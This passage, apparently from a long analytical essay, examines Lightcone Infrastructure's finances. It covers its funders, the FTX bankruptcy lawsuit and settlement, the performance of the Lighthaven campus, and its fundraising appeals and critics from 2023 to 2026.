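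Bergal warned that even the unprompted answers might be skewed. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the kinds of organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought more about projects it funded because they knew who was asking. Habryka concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives, and called the case that it was the best "kind of unstable". The unprompted counts make even the weaker conclusion doubtful. His figures also left out the cost of building the campus. That was sensible for judging past work, but donations to the 2023 appeal would have gone largely towards the Inn and possibly to FTX's creditors.

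A larger problem with counting the people an organisation brings into a field is that bringing them in is only good if the field does good. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that his wider community had probably done about as much harm as good, with "unclear overall sign". He believed that Lightcone had reduced much of that harm, but neither survey measured this.

The surveys also can't show what would have happened without LessWrong. In the 2024 comments, Czynski argued that the revived site had drawn discussion away from independent blogs and made the discussion worse. Another commenter checked this against the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, a popular writer on LessWrong. Mowshowitz's posts received 284 comments in three months of early 2017, before the relaunch. A series of 17 posts in 2020 received 259 comments on the blog in two months, and even more on LessWrong.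 These counts are evidence that LessWrong didn't simply take readers from other sites, but they cover only one blog, and Czynski complained mainly about the quality of the comments.

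## Where the money came from, and what happened to the debts and the campus

Lightcone had no money left when Habryka published the June 2023 appeal. Habryka wrote on the EA Forum in 2024 that paying the last renovation bills in early 2023 had used up Lightcone's cash and left it in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

### Who paid in 2023

Lightcone survived the year largely on a few big gifts. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka thanked Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for giving $1 million each. Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Habryka did not say whether the June post had prompted any of these gifts.

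In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years. This included the $370,000 exit grant, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was already withdrawing from the campus. Spread evenly, the total is $1.48 million a year. Adding the four named gifts brings the first year to about $3.6 million, above the appeal's $3 million minimum. The SFF also gave money, which Habryka described as barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed.

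He had also asked Open Philanthropy and the SFF for money to give back to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the SFF didn't tell him whether its grant was meant for that.

Habryka later wrote that Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. The first figure is fairly close to the total in his June 2023 table, which is $7.3 million without the added property value.

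### The lawsuit

FTX's lawyers sued on 13 May 2024. Five FTX companies filed the case in the Delaware bankruptcy court, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The main claim was for fraudulent transfer. The defendants were CFAR and the subsidiary that had bought the Inn, along with FTX's own foundation and a company called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. Habryka had set up Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. for future projects, and said it had never done more than hold $50 in a bank account. The Lightcone that had received the grants was legally part of CFAR.

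The lawyers wanted about $4.9 million. This probably includes the $1 million deposit on the Inn, although Protos describes the deposit as a further sum. The 14 transfers that followed the first grant totaled $2.9 million. Ten made up the $1.5 million October grant and two were the deposit payments, which leaves $400,000 for the other two. Without the deposit, the claim comes to $3.9 million, almost the same as the $4 million in grants that Habryka had listed publicly, so the two sides roughly agreed on how much FTX had given.

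Habryka said that the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone. The title company held it in escrow (held by a neutral party until a sale is complete), and it was due to go back to FTX just as FTX went bankrupt. By his account, the title company wrote to FTX's usual address without success, then asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. In 2024 he believed, but wasn't certain, that the title company still had the money. FTX's lawyers could easily have checked this with the title company, and he was frustrated that they had included the deposit in the claim anyway.

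His denial that FTX money bought the property is harder to check. The lawyers suspected that much of the October grant had gone towards the purchase and renovation, but they made the allegation before seeing Lightcone's accounts. FTX gave the grant for general support, and Lightcone was using grants to cover renovation costs beyond its loan. Even if Lightcone spent all of FTX's money on offices and websites, that left more of its other donors' money for the building.

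### Why Lightcone had not paid FTX back

FTX's lawyers complained that CFAR had ignored their messages for months in 2023. According to Protos, CFAR responded only after they filed a motion in October seeking information through the court. Habryka admitted that he had left some messages unanswered. Everyone he consulted had told him to hire a lawyer first, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. He recalled that all of them advised him to wait, because it was unclear whether FTX's estate could settle such claims yet, and the estate would use anything he told it against him. He later thought that following this advice was "kind of a mistake", although he did not feel very guilty about it.

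A commenter on the EA Forum asked why Lightcone hadn't returned the money, given how often Habryka had criticised EA's part in the FTX disaster. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several EA organisations, had paid FTX's estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of its FTX grants before anyone knew about the fraud. He said he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to.

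Before the suit, Lightcone had offered FTX's estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said this was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected the offer and made no counter-offer. Another commenter calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and asked whether it would also have ended the claims against CFAR and the subsidiary. Lightcone's limited funds would be a weaker reason for the estate to accept a low offer if the other defendants could pay more. Habryka declined to answer for legal reasons.

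The two also disagreed about what the law should be. Habryka thought the current law was unfair to charities, and noted that several judges had called for reform while ruling against them. A 1998 federal law protects some charitable gifts in bankruptcy, but only those from individuals, and he wanted it to cover companies and foundations too. The commenter replied that this wouldn't have saved Lightcone, because the protection doesn't apply when a donor intended to defraud creditors. A shorter time limit for claims wouldn't work well either, because FTX had made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months, and a limit short enough to exempt them would encourage failing companies to give away whatever they had left. The commenter also pointed out that the grants had at least paid for some of Lightcone's charitable work, while FTX's victims had received nothing in exchange for the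 money.

### The settlement

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million before Habryka's next appeal in late 2024. He wrote that it had ended up giving FTX's estate "around half" of what it had received, but $1.7 million is 43% of the $4 million in grants he had listed, or 35% of the $4.9 million in the lawsuit. The settlement was $1 million more than the offer the estate had rejected.

Legal fees took another 15% of the FTX money, about $600,000. The settlement and the fees together cost $2.3 million, well over half of the grants. Habryka also spent most of his energy on the defence for a year, and put off a plan for a new research institute because he did not want to start it inside an organisation that FTX was suing.

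Tallinn and the SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn planned to pay only half of whatever the SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. Lightcone did not have to cover the remaining $410,000, and Habryka wrote that Tallinn thought the lower figure was fairer. The arrangement would end once the SFF had recommended $2.58 million in total. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure*, an automatically checked database entry, lists the SFF's 2025 grant as $1,311,000. If that is the amount before the deduction, that grant would have paid off about half of the advance.

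### How the campus performed

Lighthaven, as Lightcone now called the Inn, attracted many more customers than Habryka had expected. The forecasting conference he was discussing with Manifold in June 2023 became Manifest, which returned in 2024. The table below gives Lighthaven's finances in millions of dollars, including the forecast for 2025 that Habryka made in late 2024.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
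|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Upkeep and other running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Revenue and costs both exceeded the forecast in both years. In 2024 they exceeded it by the same amount, so Lighthaven lost exactly what Habryka had predicted. Some of the extra spending went on building improvements, which may have helped attract customers the next year. The campus was also out of use for much of 2024.

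The 2025 loss includes about $300,000 of property tax. Lightcone had applied for a charitable exemption from the tax, which, if granted, would bring a refund and reduce the loss to about $100,000.

Lightcone also had a cash problem in 2024 that the loss in the table does not show. Lighthaven took in $200,000 more than its running costs that year, but Lightcone could not afford the $1 million of interest due in November and postponed the payment, so it had to pay two years' interest in 2025.

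Habryka forecast only $100,000 to $200,000 of extra revenue for 2026, because MATS was moving its summer programme to its own building. In 2025 MATS had paid about $1.2 million for five months of bookings, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. He expected its departure to help in the long run, since almost every other programme paid more per day, but he doubted that Lightcone could fill the gap within a year.

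Lightcone has paid only interest on the loan. CinnasVerses, a commenter on an internet forum, quoted a June 2026 LessWrong post that described an "interest-only mortgage held by a philanthropist". The borrower on such a mortgage repays none of the original sum until the end of the term, so Lightcone probably still owed Tallinn the full $20 million.

### Good Ventures withdraws

By late 2024 Good Ventures had stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. He said it could no longer use Good Ventures' money for an organisation that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work and there were other strong reasons to fund it. He found the exact limits confusing, but had no doubt that Lightcone was outside them.

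Lightcone had received some bad publicity that year. Protos, following The Guardian, reported that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at conferences at Lighthaven. Habryka did not connect Good Ventures' decision to this coverage or any other particular event.

Habryka estimated very roughly that two thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding sources were gone and that another sixth would go towards the settlement, leaving a sixth. The SFF could not easily replace the lost money. About half of its evaluators usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for work on existential risk, because Habryka helped to manage it.

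Habryka argued that Lightcone was an unusually good choice for individual donors because its former funders still thought well of its work and had left for other reasons. Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly supported him in a comment on the 2024 appeal. Rose thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that many readers could reasonably consider Lightcone among their best options for donating. But Good Ventures had withdrawn before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew its support, and Rose was not sure whether Open Philanthropy would have done so.

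Rose also had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, and thought the value of extra money fell faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten. Rose called this factor "very made-up", but the reason for it is sensible. Users write most of the site's content, so its past success is weak evidence of what another dollar would add.

### The appeals of 2024 and 2025

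In late 2024, when Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, Habryka asked for $3 million to fund the next 12 months. Unlike the 2023 appeal, this one was long and included budgets, evidence of impact and an account of the settlement. It also had three targets. The first million would cover the postponed interest and keep Lightcone going until May, the second would fund it until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

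The appeal raised just over $2 million, and Lightcone's two interest payments to Tallinn in 2025 came to $2 million. Habryka had considered borrowing against a building next door that Lightcone owned outright, worth about $1 million, but commercial lenders offered poor rates. Grants from the SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made the loan unnecessary. Donations for the year roughly matched the $3.1 million Lightcone needed: $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 for Lighthaven's loss and $1 million for the postponed interest.

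Habryka appealed again in December 2025, when Lightcone had less than a month's money left. He wanted $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If Lightcone could not raise at least $1.4 million, he expected to close it, start selling Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's archive. The SFF agreed to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but the settlement arrangement halved the rate.

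By early June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations towards the $2 million goal. That total was only slightly above the amount Habryka said Lightcone needed to survive, but it may leave out gifts that donors made in other ways.

### The case against donating

In a 2025 EA Forum post, Mikhail Samin advised people not to donate to Lightcone. Samin argued that Lightcone could use its resources in ways its community would not endorse, and that Habryka put personal conflicts above shared goals. Samin also knew donors who regretted their gifts, and thought LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone was spending. Habryka summarized this criticism in his December 2025 appeal, alongside comments from people who recommended donating.

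A reader of the 2024 appeal similarly thought that Lightcone's staff should take half pay while it was struggling to survive. Lightcone was spending $1.4 million a year on six salaries, about $230,000 each, so this would have saved $700,000 a year. The reader also suggested charging Lighthaven's regular customers nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt. Lightcone's salaries were already meant to be about 30% below industry pay, and by December 2025 Habryka had not raised them for some time, so the gap had grown.

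Habryka did not think that LessWrong could survive on basic maintenance. The original site still had servers, moderators and bug fixes, but it declined quickly once development stopped, partly because it did not adapt to mobile phones. He guessed that the current site would fade within three or four years if development slowed a lot. One reader who had doubted the value of new features said this argument made them significantly more optimistic about paying for the work. Habryka also considered advertising, but estimated that it would earn about $40,000 a year, while LessWrong cost more than $1 million.

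Another critic accepted that Lightcone was useful but preferred to give elsewhere, and used invented numbers to explain why. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, then a donation to Lightcone is worth two points, twice the value of a donation to an average project. But if the best policy work is worth five points, a donor who can identify it should fund it directly. On this view, Lightcone is a better choice for donors who are unsure which kind of safety work matters most.
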